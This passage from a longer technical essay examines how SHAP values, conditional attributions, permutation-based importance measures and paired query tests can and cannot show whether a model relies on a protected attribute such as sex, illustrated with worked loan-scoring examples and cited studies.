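A zero score proves much less, particularly for a single prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, each either 0 or 1. If the first feature is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second feature is. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both features are 1, changing the second leaves the output at 1, while changing the first raises it to 1.5, so only the first feature matters for this input.

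SHAP gives the opposite result. The average output over all four inputs is 0.75. Learning the first feature before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. Learning it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes average to zero, so the feature that decides this prediction gets a SHAP value of 0, and the other gets 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar examples with continuous features and smooth functions, and want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

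Averaging absolute SHAP values over all inputs removes the problem in this example. The first feature has a SHAP value of zero at two of the four inputs and +0.5 or −0.5 at the other two, so its average absolute value is 0.25. Raskutti and colleagues describe the same kind of cancellation for a version of SHAP based on causal interventions, but know of no evidence that it is common in practice. Integrated Gradients has the same weakness, because positive and negative gradients along its path can cancel. A zero at a single input is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the feature, and it is more useful to ask whether a feature the model uses can have a SHAP value of zero on every input in the data.

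### Zero everywhere in the data

A feature with an aggregate SHAP value of 0 can still affect a model's output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show this with an example that has two features, where the points that can occur form a ring in the plane. The function's output changes with the first feature, even between points on the ring that have the same second feature. Yet the first feature's SHAP value is exactly 0 at every point on the ring, so its aggregate SHAP value is also 0. Dropping features based on this score would remove one that affects the output on real inputs.

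This happens because marginal SHAP fills in the features outside S with values from other rows of the data. When the data form a ring, many of the resulting points fall in the hole or in the corners outside the ring. The model's outputs at these points still enter the average, although no real input will fall there.

For example, suppose that x₁ and x₂ can each be low, middle or high, and that only four of the nine combinations occur, all equally often. These four have exactly one feature in the middle, so they form a ring around the central cell of the grid. The table shows the model's outputs, with brackets around the combinations that never occur.

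| | x₂ low | x₂ middle | x₂ high |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ low | (0.8) | 0.4 | (0.8) |
| x₁ middle | 0.5 | (0.5) | 0.5 |
| x₁ high | (0.2) | 0.6 | (0.2) |

When x₂ is in the middle, the output is 0.4 for low x₁ and 0.6 for high x₁, so the model uses x₁ on inputs that do occur. The average output over the data is 0.5. For the input with low x₁ and middle x₂, if x₁ comes first, SHAP averages over x₂, which is low in a quarter of the data, in the middle in half and high in a quarter. The expected output is then ¼ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.4 + ¼ · 0.8 = 0.6, a change of +0.1. If x₂ comes first, the expected output stays at 0.5, and adding x₁ lowers it to 0.4, a change of −0.1. The SHAP value of x₁ is the average of the two changes, which is 0. The same holds for high x₁ with the signs reversed, and both changes are zero for the other two inputs, so the aggregate SHAP value of x₁ is 0.

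The change of +0.1 comes entirely from the two outputs of 0.8, which belong to combinations that never occur. Training does little to constrain such outputs, because they don't affect the model's accuracy. Normal training is unlikely to produce a SHAP value of exactly zero this way, but arbitrary outputs outside the data can still shrink or inflate the value. Someone who wants to hide what a model does can also build it so that explanations of this kind look harmless.

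### Checking every combination

To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose looking at more inputs, those in the extended support. It contains every combination of values that the features take individually, whether or not the combination occurs. In the small example, it is the whole grid. At the cell where both features are low, learning x₁ first changes the expected output by +0.1 and learning it second changes it by +0.3. The SHAP value of x₁ is the average, 0.2, which shows that the model uses x₁.

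They prove that the output does not depend on feature i anywhere on the extended support if and only if feature i's SHAP value is zero at every point of that support.

With two features the proof is short. Write v₁(x₁) for the expected output when one knows only x₁, and v₂(x₂) for the expected output when one knows only x₂. A SHAP value of zero for x₁ means that

f(x₁, x₂) + v₁(x₁) = v₂(x₂) + v(∅)

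The right-hand side depends only on x₂, so we can write it as c(x₂). Then f(x₁, x₂) = c(x₂) − v₁(x₁). Averaging both sides over x₂ turns the left-hand side into v₁(x₁), by definition, and the right-hand side into a constant minus v₁(x₁). So v₁(x₁) must be a constant, and f depends only on x₂. The averaging step combines each value of x₁ with every value of x₂, so the equation has to hold for all combinations. In the grid, it holds for the four combinations that occur and fails at the corners, which is why x₁ could have zero SHAP values throughout the data.

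For more features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the SHAP formula into two parts. Tf is the weighted average of all the terms v(S ∪ {i}), and Uf is the weighted average of all the terms v(S), so the SHAP value is Tf − Uf. Uf never depends on feature i, so if the SHAP values are all zero, Tf equals Uf and does not depend on feature i either. They must then show that the averaging in T cannot have erased a dependence that f had. One of the terms in Tf is f itself, with weight 1/d, because knowing all the features gives the exact output. Using the theory of Lie algebras, they show that this term guarantees that T is invertible and never shrinks any of its eigenfunctions by more than a factor of d. So if Tf does not depend on feature i, neither does f. The ring example came from a computer search, and the same search found no example once they required the SHAP values to be zero on the whole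 extended support.

### How much a small value guarantees

Aggregate SHAP values computed for real models are rarely exactly zero, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a bound for small values. Suppose the outputs of f lie between 0 and 1, and the aggregate SHAP value of feature i, computed entirely on the extended distribution, is at most ε. Then some function g that ignores feature i has a mean squared difference from f of less than d²ε over the same distribution.

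The loan model shows how loose this bound can be. Its extended distribution is the ordinary one, so ε = 0.020 for sex, and with d = 3 the bound is 9 × 0.020 = 0.18. The best function without sex is 0.4 + 0.5·I − 0.2·R, which is wrong by 0.2 for the 10% of applicants who are rural and right for everyone else. Its mean squared error is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, so the bound is 45 times the actual error. Ignoring all three features and predicting the average score of 0.63 for every applicant would give a mean squared error of only 0.07, so a bound of 0.18 for dropping sex alone gives the lender no assurance.

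If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the constant prediction 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25, so a bound above 0.25 is uninformative. The bound is below 0.25 only when ε is less than 1/(4d²), which is 0.028 for three features, 0.0025 for ten and 0.000025 for a hundred.

The bound is loose partly because of one step in the proof. The proof first bounds the squared error by d² times the mean *squared* SHAP value. Every SHAP value lies between −1 and 1, so its square is no larger than its absolute value, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues replace the square with the absolute value to get a bound in terms of the mean absolute SHAP value, the score people use. For sex in the loan model, the mean squared SHAP value is 0.0013, and nine times that is about 0.012. This is still three times the true error, but it is below the 0.07 error from ignoring every feature. Anyone who has the individual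 SHAP values can calculate this sharper bound from them.

Even a tight bound is more useful to an engineer than to an auditor. An engineer who wants a smaller model needs to know how much accuracy it would lose without the feature, and an average over all cases is a reasonable measure of that. An auditor wants to know whether the current model treats anyone differently because of sex. The squared error is only 0.004, but if the lender switched to the best function that doesn't use sex and kept its threshold of 0.6, high-income rural women, who make up 2.5% of all applicants, would go from rejection to approval. Like the aggregate SHAP value, the squared error is smaller when the affected group is smaller.

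### Shuffled data and real data

Exact SHAP values require v(S) for all 2^d sets of features, so most people use an approximation called KernelSHAP. It samples sets of features, fits a weighted linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features S contains, and uses the regression coefficients as the SHAP values. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, nobody has established how close these coefficients come to the true SHAP values. Their result for KernelSHAP doesn't depend on how close they are. They treat the limit that KernelSHAP approaches with unlimited data as a score in its own right and prove the same kind of guarantee for it. The bound becomes d²(ε + η), where η measures how far the computed values are from that limit.

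To do this, the user shuffles each column and gives KernelSHAP the shuffled table as both the background data and the cases to explain. The software needs no change. In the nine-cell example, the four corners make up a quarter of the shuffled rows and have SHAP values of ±0.2, so with exact SHAP values the aggregate for x₁ rises from 0 to 0.05.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say better methods exist for choosing features, and they offer this one to people who already use aggregate SHAP values. Most of the ten published studies they list as examples used the scores to pick top features for closer study, and the researchers were cautious about deleting the rest.

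If the SHAP values are zero on the whole extended support, the conclusion also holds for real data, because every real input belongs to the extended support. If they are merely small, the theorem bounds only an average over shuffled rows, and real rows may be a tiny fraction of those. Suppose a table has ten yes-or-no features that always agree with one another, and each is "yes" in half of the rows. Only one shuffled row in 512 has ten matching values, so the average error on real rows could be up to 512 times the average over shuffled rows.

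Conversely, a model can use a feature that could be dropped without changing any real prediction. Raskutti and colleagues consider a model that averages two features that are always equal. Similarly, the lender's table might record sex in two columns, one from the application form and one from an identity document, and the model might take 0.2 points from rural applicants for each column that contains "woman". If the columns always agree, the lender can delete either one and recover the same scores from the other. By Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition, each column is safe to discard on the real data, since no two real applicants differ in only one of them. On the shuffled data, the columns disagree half of the time, and neither is safe to discard. An auditor should prefer the result on the shuffled data, because it would be wrong to conclude from the two results on the real data that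 the model ignores sex.

### Changing the feature and asking again

A more direct test is to take an input, change only the feature in question, and compare the two outputs. This paired test requires only query access to the model. Because it involves no averaging, it avoids the small non-zero values for sex that SHAP gives to urban applicants.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries such an audit needs. An auditor sends inputs to a data scientist who holds a confidential model, and receives the predicted label for each one, possibly with an explanation. A pair of inputs that differ only in the feature of interest is responsive if their predicted labels differ. The feature's sensitivity is the probability that a randomly drawn pair is responsive, and the feature is sensitive if at least one responsive pair exists. The auditor must answer "no" whenever the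 sensitivity is zero, and "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ whenever it exceeds a chosen threshold ε. No finite number of queries can guarantee an answer for sensitivities between zero and ε.

The simplest auditor draws pairs at random and answers "yes" as soon as it finds a responsive one. If the sensitivity is s, n pairs all fail to respond with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so the number of pairs needed to detect a sensitivity of ε with failure probability δ grows roughly as (1/ε) · log(1/δ). In the lender's case, the responsive pairs are those with a high income and a rural address, which make up 5% of pairs drawn from the applicants. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048, testing 59 pairs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The number depends on what the auditor compares and where the pairs come from.

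| What the auditor tests | Responsive pairs | Pairs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions, pairs drawn from applicants | 5% | 59 |
| Scores, pairs drawn from applicants | 10% | 29 |
| Decisions, all combinations of income and address equally likely | 25% | 11 |
| Decisions, pairs drawn from applicants, only 1% of them rural | 0.5% | 598 |

Access to the scores halves the work because they also show the effect on low-income rural women, whom the lender rejects in any case. It also helps to sample every combination of feature values equally often, because the people affected are rare among applicants but not among possible inputs.

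A single responsive pair proves that the model uses the feature, and an auditor can show it to anyone who doubts the finding. Unresponsive pairs prove much less. After 59 in a row, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of pairs are responsive. Lowering that bound to one pair in a thousand takes 2,995. The loan model has only four combinations of income and address, so an auditor could test them all with eight queries and know for certain. With 30 yes-or-no features there are about 537 million pairs, and proving that a feature is never used generally requires access to the model's internal structure.

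Changing one feature can also produce an input that never occurs. In the Austrian job-seeker model, care obligations count only for women, so changing the sex of a woman with care obligations produces a man with care obligations, an input the system was never meant to score. If the two outputs differ, the function depends on sex, but this does not show that the difference affects any real person. An auditor who cares about real cases can leave such pairs out, but will then test fewer people.

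Barach uses paired tests to audit individual hiring decisions. His method, the AI Bias Firewall, separates a candidate's qualifications from protected attributes and their close proxies. It replaces the protected values with those of the group that has the higher success rate, scores the candidate again, and flags the decision if the outcome changes. This takes two queries per candidate. On the loan model, it would flag exactly the high-income rural women.

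Barach tested it on public data instead of real hiring records. One dataset was the 1994 census data, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a decision to advance the candidate. He also tested the protected features' share of the total attribution for each decision. He measured how well each score separated decisions that flipped from those that did not by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The attribution share had an area of 0.265, so decisions that did *not* flip tended to have higher shares. The size of the score change had an area of 0.963, but this result is less informative than the attribution share's failure, because Barach defines a biased decision by the same two queries that produce the score change.

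Attribution shares fail because they don't reflect how close an applicant is to the threshold. In the loan model, a high-income rural woman and a low-income rural woman both have absolute SHAP values of 0.25 for income, 0.27 for address and 0.11 for sex, so sex accounts for about 17% of the total for each. But the first woman would get the loan if she were a man, and the second would not.

Barach acknowledges that a flag proves influence but that the absence of a flag does not rule it out, since the method tests only the proxies the user has listed. On the census data, the method replaces sex, race and age together, so a flag shows that at least one of them mattered but does not by itself show which.

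### Audits that also use explanations

Yadav and colleagues ask whether an auditor needs fewer queries when each label comes with a local explanation. The answer depends on the type of model and the type of explanation.

The best case is a linear classifier with counterfactual explanations. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the d features, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, and returns one label if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. It depends on a feature exactly when that feature's weight is not zero. A counterfactual explanation is the closest input with the other label, in straight-line distance. The shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, along the vector of weights, so the input and its counterfactual differ by a multiple of that vector. An auditor can therefore submit one input and check whether the counterfactual changed the feature of interest. For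 example, if a rejected applicant's counterfactual has a higher income and lower debts but the same age, the weight of age is zero. One query is enough for any number of features, whereas learning the whole classifier from labels alone takes a number of queries proportional to d.

The result depends on knowing in advance that the model is linear. In the loan model, the only single change that would get a low-income urban woman approved is a change to her income. An auditor who applied the one-query rule to her would wrongly conclude that the lender ignores sex.

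Anchors help less reliably. For a linear classifier, Yadav and colleagues define an anchor as a region around the input in which every point has the same label, so the auditor can label other points in the region without querying the model. In the worst case, the region is a line of points that add nothing to the original label, and the auditor needs about as many queries as without explanations. With more typical anchors, simulated as boxes of a fixed size around each input, the auditor learned a classifier on the census data more accurately with less than half as many queries. This experiment measured how quickly the auditor learned the weights, which Yadav and colleagues take as a measure of how quickly it could complete the audit.

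For decision trees, the explanation is the path from the root to the leaf, which lists the conditions the input met. The auditor answers "yes" if the feature of interest appears on the path. Otherwise, it changes the value of one feature on the path so that the next input takes a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree, but in the experiments it was far smaller.

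| Dataset and feature | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that test the feature | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Census income, gender | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, sex | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

However, the two methods test for slightly different things. The random-pair test stops when a label changes, while the path method stops when it finds the feature in the tree. Standard tree-building software can create a split on sex whose two branches both end in the same label. If a tree's only split on sex is of this kind, the path method would return "yes" even though changing sex would never change a label. Part of the saving in the table may therefore arise because the path method's test is easier to satisfy.

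All these savings also assume that the data scientist returns honest explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* proves that checking them can take a very large number of queries.

### Questions that queries cannot settle

Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that give the same output on every input must also agree on the property. Feature sensitivity is testable because two such models have the same responsive pairs. If a property is not testable, two models can differ on it and still give the same output for every query, so no number of queries can tell them apart.

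An auditor can't tell from a model's outputs whether a tree contains a split on sex, since a split with the same label on both sides leaves every output unchanged. The auditor also can't tell whether the lender's formula multiplies sex by address, because A·R and min(A, R) are equal for all eight possible applicants, so a model written either way returns the same scores. The outputs also don't reveal what the developers intended, or whether they considered removing sex and decided against it. To learn these things, the auditor has to examine the code or training records, or talk to the people involved.

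Whether we can test this also depends on which inputs the auditor may use. Suppose again that the lender's table records sex in two columns that always agree. One model uses only the first column, and another uses both and gives each half the weight. The two models give real applicants identical scores, so an auditor restricted to real applicants cannot tell whether the lender's model uses the second column. An auditor who may submit applications in which the columns disagree can tell by comparing two rural applications that differ only in the second column. The restricted auditor can still establish that changing both columns together changes the score, which is what matters to a rural woman who applies for a loan.

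## Use by the model and correlation in the data

A lender that removes sex from its data and retrains its model may still give women lower scores if the remaining features act as proxies for sex. "Does the model rely on sex?" can therefore mean either whether the model's output changes when only sex changes, or whether the inputs the model uses carry information about sex. Marginal SHAP values reflect the first meaning, and conditional SHAP values reflect the second.

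### One prediction, two sets of SHAP values

Suppose a lender's score is −P, where P is 1 for applicants who work part-time and 0 for everyone else. Sex, A, is again 1 for women. Half of the applicants are women, and 90% of women and 10% of men work part-time. Half of all applicants therefore work part-time, so the average score is −0.5. A woman who works part-time gets −1.

The table shows v(S), the expected score when only some of her features are known. The other features are filled in from all applicants (marginal) or only from those who share her known values (conditional).

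| What one knows about her | Expected score, marginal | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| She is a woman | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| She works part-time | −1 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |

The columns differ only in the second row. In the marginal version, learning that she is a woman changes nothing, because the model ignores sex. In the conditional version it lowers the expected score to −0.9, because 90% of women work part-time. Averaging over the two orders in which one can learn the features gives:

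- marginal: sex 0, part-time work −0.5
- conditional: sex ½ · (−0.4) + ½ · 0 = −0.2, part-time work ½ · (−0.5) + ½ · (−0.1) = −0.3

Both pairs of values add up to −0.5, the difference between her score and the average. The conditional value of sex is −0.2 for every woman, including those who work full-time, and +0.2 for every man. Its size grows with the correlation between sex and part-time work. If A and P were equal for everyone, her values for sex and part-time work would be −0.25 each, and they would be the same for a model that used only sex.

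The conditional version can also assign a value of 0 to a feature that the model uses. Suppose the lender changes the score to −P + ⅔·A, which gives every woman a bonus of two thirds of a point. For a part-time woman, the conditional value of sex is then 0, because the bonus cancels the effect of what sex indicates about part-time work. The marginal value of sex is +0.33.

### Which version is right

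Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version, which Lundberg and Lee treated as an approximation, is the correct definition of SHAP. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program, and the program's output depends only on the entered values. Sex may influence working hours in the world, but changing the entered sex doesn't change the entered hours. To find the effect of one entered value, one therefore sets it and lets the others vary as they do in the population. In the notation of causal inference, the expected output after such an intervention is E[f | do(x_S)], which they show equals the marginal v(S).

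Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum's main example is a model that returns its first feature, x₁, when a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁ and both are equally likely to be 0 or 1. Conditional Shapley values give the unused x₂ a value of +¼ or −¼. This is consistent with the rule that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing, because the rule concerns v, the expected output given the known features, and learning x₂ changes v. They therefore advise against replacing the marginal distribution in SHAP software with a better estimate of the conditional one.

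Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, make the same criticism and explain what it means for fairness. If a developer ensures that a model ignores a feature, a conditional SHAP value could still lead people to believe the model uses it. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features, yet the other seven received non-zero conditional values.

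Sundararajan and Najmi also found the conditional version hard to compute from real data. The simplest estimate of v(S) averages the model's output over the rows that match the known values. If none of a patient's values appear elsewhere in the table, only the patient's own row matches, so the first feature in any order gets the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same score. They report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Counting nearby rows as matches helps, but it is unclear how near the rows should be.

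They prefer a method called Baseline Shapley, which takes the values of missing features from a single chosen input. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's unchangeable features, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. This would be a poor choice for an audit, because a baseline with the same sex as the applicant gives sex a value of 0 however the model uses it.

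The argument for the conditional version starts from the fact that the marginal version evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland, who work on risk management, object that these inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large values. For example, a model might add ten times the income on an applicant's form and subtract ten times the income on the tax return. If the two incomes always agree, these terms cancel in every applicant's score. The marginal version still gives the two features large values with opposite signs, while the conditional version gives both 0.

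Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. They compared the two on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, using a logistic regression that predicts default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them in that order with their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost certain to happen, because a feature's marginal SHAP value in a logistic regression equals the fall in the log odds when that feature is set to its average, so the marginal ranking puts the replacements that lower the risk most first.

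In their second test, which concerned the data, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional values give some credit to the correlated genes that the model dropped. But marginal values worked about as well with an Elastic Net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated features. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

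*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes a similar distinction, recommending the marginal version for explaining a model and the conditional one for explaining the larger system around it. It adds that regulators may want to know how a model treats hypothetical cases, even ones outside the real data. It also considers a third version for analysts who know which real-world features cause which. It calls this version "interventional", but Chen and colleagues use that name for the marginal one.

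*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) develops such a version and splits each value into a direct and an indirect part. If being a woman makes part-time work more likely, the part-time woman's sex gets −0.2, all of it indirect. If sex and part-time work were correlated only because of how the lender recruits applicants, setting a person's sex would not change P, and sex would get 0. The conditional version gives −0.2 in both cases. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) objects that the conditional version thus turns correlations into causal effects that don't exist, and concludes that nobody should use it when features are correlated. The two versions agree when features are independent, so this amounts to rejecting the conditional version altogether.

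The marginal version is better for an auditor who wants to find out whether f uses sex. The conditional value of sex mixes the model's use of sex with the information that other inputs carry about it. The two can cancel, as in the ⅔ example, so it's safer to measure them separately.

### Importance measured by prediction error

SHAP values describe a model's output, whether or not that output is accurate. Other measures compare the predictions with the target, the quantity the model is supposed to predict, such as whether an applicant repaid a loan. Each removes a feature in some way and records how much the loss (the average prediction error) increases.

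Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values, which breaks the feature's connection with the target and with all other features. Conditional importance instead replaces each value with one drawn from people whose other features are the same, which preserves the correlations between features. Relative importance matches people on only a chosen set of features. LOCO retrains the model without the feature, whereas leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI) trains a model on that feature alone and compares it with a constant prediction.

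*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduces SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss. The value v(S) is the reduction in loss, compared with always predicting the average, when the model knows only the features in S. A feature's SAGE value is its average contribution to that reduction over all orderings of the features. Covert and colleagues define v(S) using the conditional distribution of the features outside S, but their algorithm uses the marginal distribution because it is easier to sample. They note that the result then reflects the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less.

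In the part-time example, suppose the target is −P plus some random noise, so that the model −P is the best possible. With squared error, the measures give:

| Measure | Sex | Part-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0 | 0.50 |
| Conditional importance | 0 | 0.18 |
| LOCO | 0 | 0.09 |
| LOCI | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| SAGE, marginal | 0 | 0.25 |

Knowing only a person's sex removes 0.16 of the 0.25 in avoidable error, but knowing it in addition to P removes no more error. The model is the same in every row, so the two non-zero values for sex reflect its correlation with part-time work.

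Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, worked out what each measure reveals about the data. They distinguish whether a feature is associated with the target on its own, given all the other features, or given a chosen set of them. The answers can differ. If a target is 1 exactly when two independent coin flips differ, neither flip helps to predict it alone, but either one determines it once the other is known. A noisy copy of a useful feature is informative alone but adds nothing once the original is known. No single score can show both whether a feature is useful alone and whether it adds to the others, because for each coin flip the score would have to be both zero and nonzero. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no importance score gives insight into more than one type of association.

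| Measure | A non-zero value shows an association with the target | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | on its own | among cases with the same target value, the feature is independent of the others |
| Conditional importance | given all other features | none |
| Relative importance | given the chosen set | among cases with the same target value and the same values in the set, the feature is independent of the rest |
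| LOCO | given all other features | both models are the best possible |
| LOCI | on its own | the model is the best possible |
| SAGE, conditional | given at least one set of other features | the model is the best possible |

Permutation importance can be positive for a feature that is unrelated to the target. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which the target Y and a feature X₁ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a second feature X₂ always equals X₁. The model is x₁ − x₂, which returns 0 for every real case, so its mean squared error is 1, the variance of Y. After X₁ is shuffled, the prediction is the difference between two independent values and has a variance of 2. The error rises to 3, so the permutation importance of X₁ is 2. This score correctly reflects that the model's output changes with X₁, but it doesn't show that X₁ is related to Y. Conditional importance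 is 0, because the only value of X₁ that fits a given X₂ is the original one.

The same thing happened with a model they trained on artificial data. The target depended on X₄, X₅ and their product, X₄ was a noisy copy of X₃, and X₁ and its near-copy X₂ were irrelevant. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance on test data, but it had learned the useless term 0.36·x₁ − 0.36·x₂, which nearly cancels in the data. Permutation importance marked X₁ and X₂ as relevant. It also missed X₃, which is associated with the target, presumably because the model relied on X₄. LOCI picked out X₃, X₄ and X₅. Conditional importance and LOCO picked out X₅, which Ewald and colleagues call the only feature that adds something to all the others, though X₄ adds a little too because X₃ matches it only approximately.

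For all these measures, a value of zero shows less than a non-zero one, because the model may have failed to learn an association that exists. Even the best possible model may ignore a feature if using it doesn't reduce the loss. For example, a feature that affects only how widely the target varies around its average doesn't help a model that minimises squared error.

Ewald and colleagues compare permutation importance and LOCO on a bicycle rental dataset with 731 days and 12 features. A random forest explains 90% of the variance in the number of rentals. Both methods rank temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 among the top six features, but they order them differently and put different features first. A high LOCO score indicates that a feature adds information to all the others. A feature can also get a high permutation score if it shares its information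 with others, as temperature and season do, or if it is merely correlated with useful features. Even the LOCO result assumes that the forest is close to the best possible model, which nobody can verify on real data.

The measures also differ in which model they describe. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), whose software package *xplainfi* implements most of the measures, distinguish importance for one trained model, for the learning algorithm, and for the true relationship in the data. Shuffling a column tests the lender's existing model. LOCO trains a new model without the feature, which can make a feature that the original model uses look unimportant. For example, if the lender's table records sex in two columns that always agree, both get a LOCO score of 0, however heavily the original model relied on them, because the new model can use the remaining column. Covert and colleagues raise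 this problem with deleting features one at a time, and note that SAGE gives two perfectly correlated features equal scores.

### Whether every accurate model relies on a feature

Two equally accurate models can rely on different features, so the importance of a feature in one model may reflect an arbitrary choice made in training. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, therefore study all the accurate models of a given type at once. They define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

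reliance = loss with the feature's values swapped between people / original loss

A model's reliance on a feature is its loss after the feature's values are swapped between observations, divided by its original loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature for its accuracy, and a ratio of 2 means that swapping the values doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio across all models in a chosen class whose loss is at most slightly higher than that of a reference model. Every accurate model in the class relies on the feature if the lowest value is well above 1, and none relies on it much if the highest is close to 1.

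In the part-time example, suppose the noise in the target has a variance of 0.1. The model −P has a loss of 0.1 and a reliance on sex of 1. The model −0.68·P − 0.32·A has a loss of 0.11, which is 10% higher. Swapping the values of sex raises that loss to 0.15, so the model's reliance on sex is about 1.36. With a 10% tolerance, the range for sex runs from 1 to at least 1.36. A lender using a model like the second one couldn't claim that accuracy requires sex as an input, because the first model is more accurate without it.

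Fisher and colleagues used the method on COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, and whose treatment of race is disputed. They couldn't examine the program, but a public dataset from Broward County, Florida, contains its scores. They selected 3,373 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian and fitted a flexible class of regression models to predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. The results therefore concern what goes into COMPAS rather than who reoffends. They allowed models a loss up to about 10% above that of the reference model.

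| Features swapped | Reliance of the reference model | Range over accurate models | 95% confidence interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some accurate imitations of COMPAS do without race and sex, and swapping these two features never raises the loss of an accurate imitation by more than 56%. All accurate imitations rely on the other three features, which are age, prior offences and the type of charge. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one in the COMPAS score. This requires assuming that their class contains an accurate model that relies on race and sex, or on unmeasured proxies for them, as much as COMPAS does. No model in the class, accurate or not, has a reliance on the other three features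 above 3.61, so COMPAS might rely on them even more.

A score with a low reliance on race may still contain information about race, because swapping race between defendants leaves their prior offences unchanged. Fisher and colleagues point out that prior convictions for minor offences can be a reasonable predictor of risk and also a proxy for race, because the police arrest some groups disproportionately often. Their division of features into "admissible" and "inadmissible" therefore involves a judgement, and the ranges depend on it.

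### Auditing a model that never receives the protected attribute

After a lender has removed sex from a model's inputs, a paired test or marginal SHAP values can only confirm the removal. *Beyond XAI* (2023), a review of obstacles to responsible AI, reports that most studies using explanations to look for bias in language models rely on feature attributions. It compares this to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair if it doesn't see the protected attribute. Another review, *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), concludes more optimistically that explanations strongly support fairness. It cites a study in which LIME showed that models predicting reoffending by juveniles relied largely on static variables. This is an easier case because the models received those variables as inputs.

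Goyal (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how participants judged and used biased models. Explanations helped them notice bias when the model used a protected feature directly, but not when it used a proxy. In both cases, explanations tended to make participants agree more with the model's biased decisions. With proxies, telling participants about the model's bias or about the correlation between the proxy and the protected attribute helped them recognize unfairness and make fairer decisions. In the part-time example, a chart showing that the score depends on part-time work would not be enough, because the auditor also needs to know that 90% of women and 10% of men work part-time. The lender's model doesn't contain that fact, so the auditor needs a sample of applicants whose sex is known.

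Chen and colleagues suggest using such a sample to compute conditional SHAP values for a feature that the model never received. They trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received a non-zero conditional value because it is correlated with the other features. An auditor could add sex in the same way, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods, such as analysing correlations, can also find proxies. The size of the value is hard to interpret. Women in the example score 0.8 lower than men on average, but their conditional SHAP values for sex are only 0.4 lower, because the other half of the gap is attributed to part-time work.

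*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) uses the SHAP values of the model's inputs instead. The auditor computes these values for people whose sex is known, then trains a second model to predict sex from them. If the second model does no better than chance, the inputs contribute to men's and women's scores in the same way. In the example, the marginal SHAP value of part-time work is −0.5 for people who work part-time and +0.5 for everyone else. Predicting "woman" for applicants with −0.5 and "man" for the rest is correct for 90% of applicants, which gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.9. The audit therefore detects the proxy even though sex has no SHAP value of its own.

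Comparing the SHAP values of men and women is a stricter test than comparing their scores. A score is the average plus the sum of its SHAP values, so if the SHAP values have the same distribution for men and women, the scores do too. But scores can match when SHAP values differ. A lender could offset the penalty for part-time work with a bonus for something else that is more common among women, and the average scores would match while individual women gained or lost. The auditor still has to choose between two versions of SHAP, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs the audit with both on four prediction tasks from US census data.

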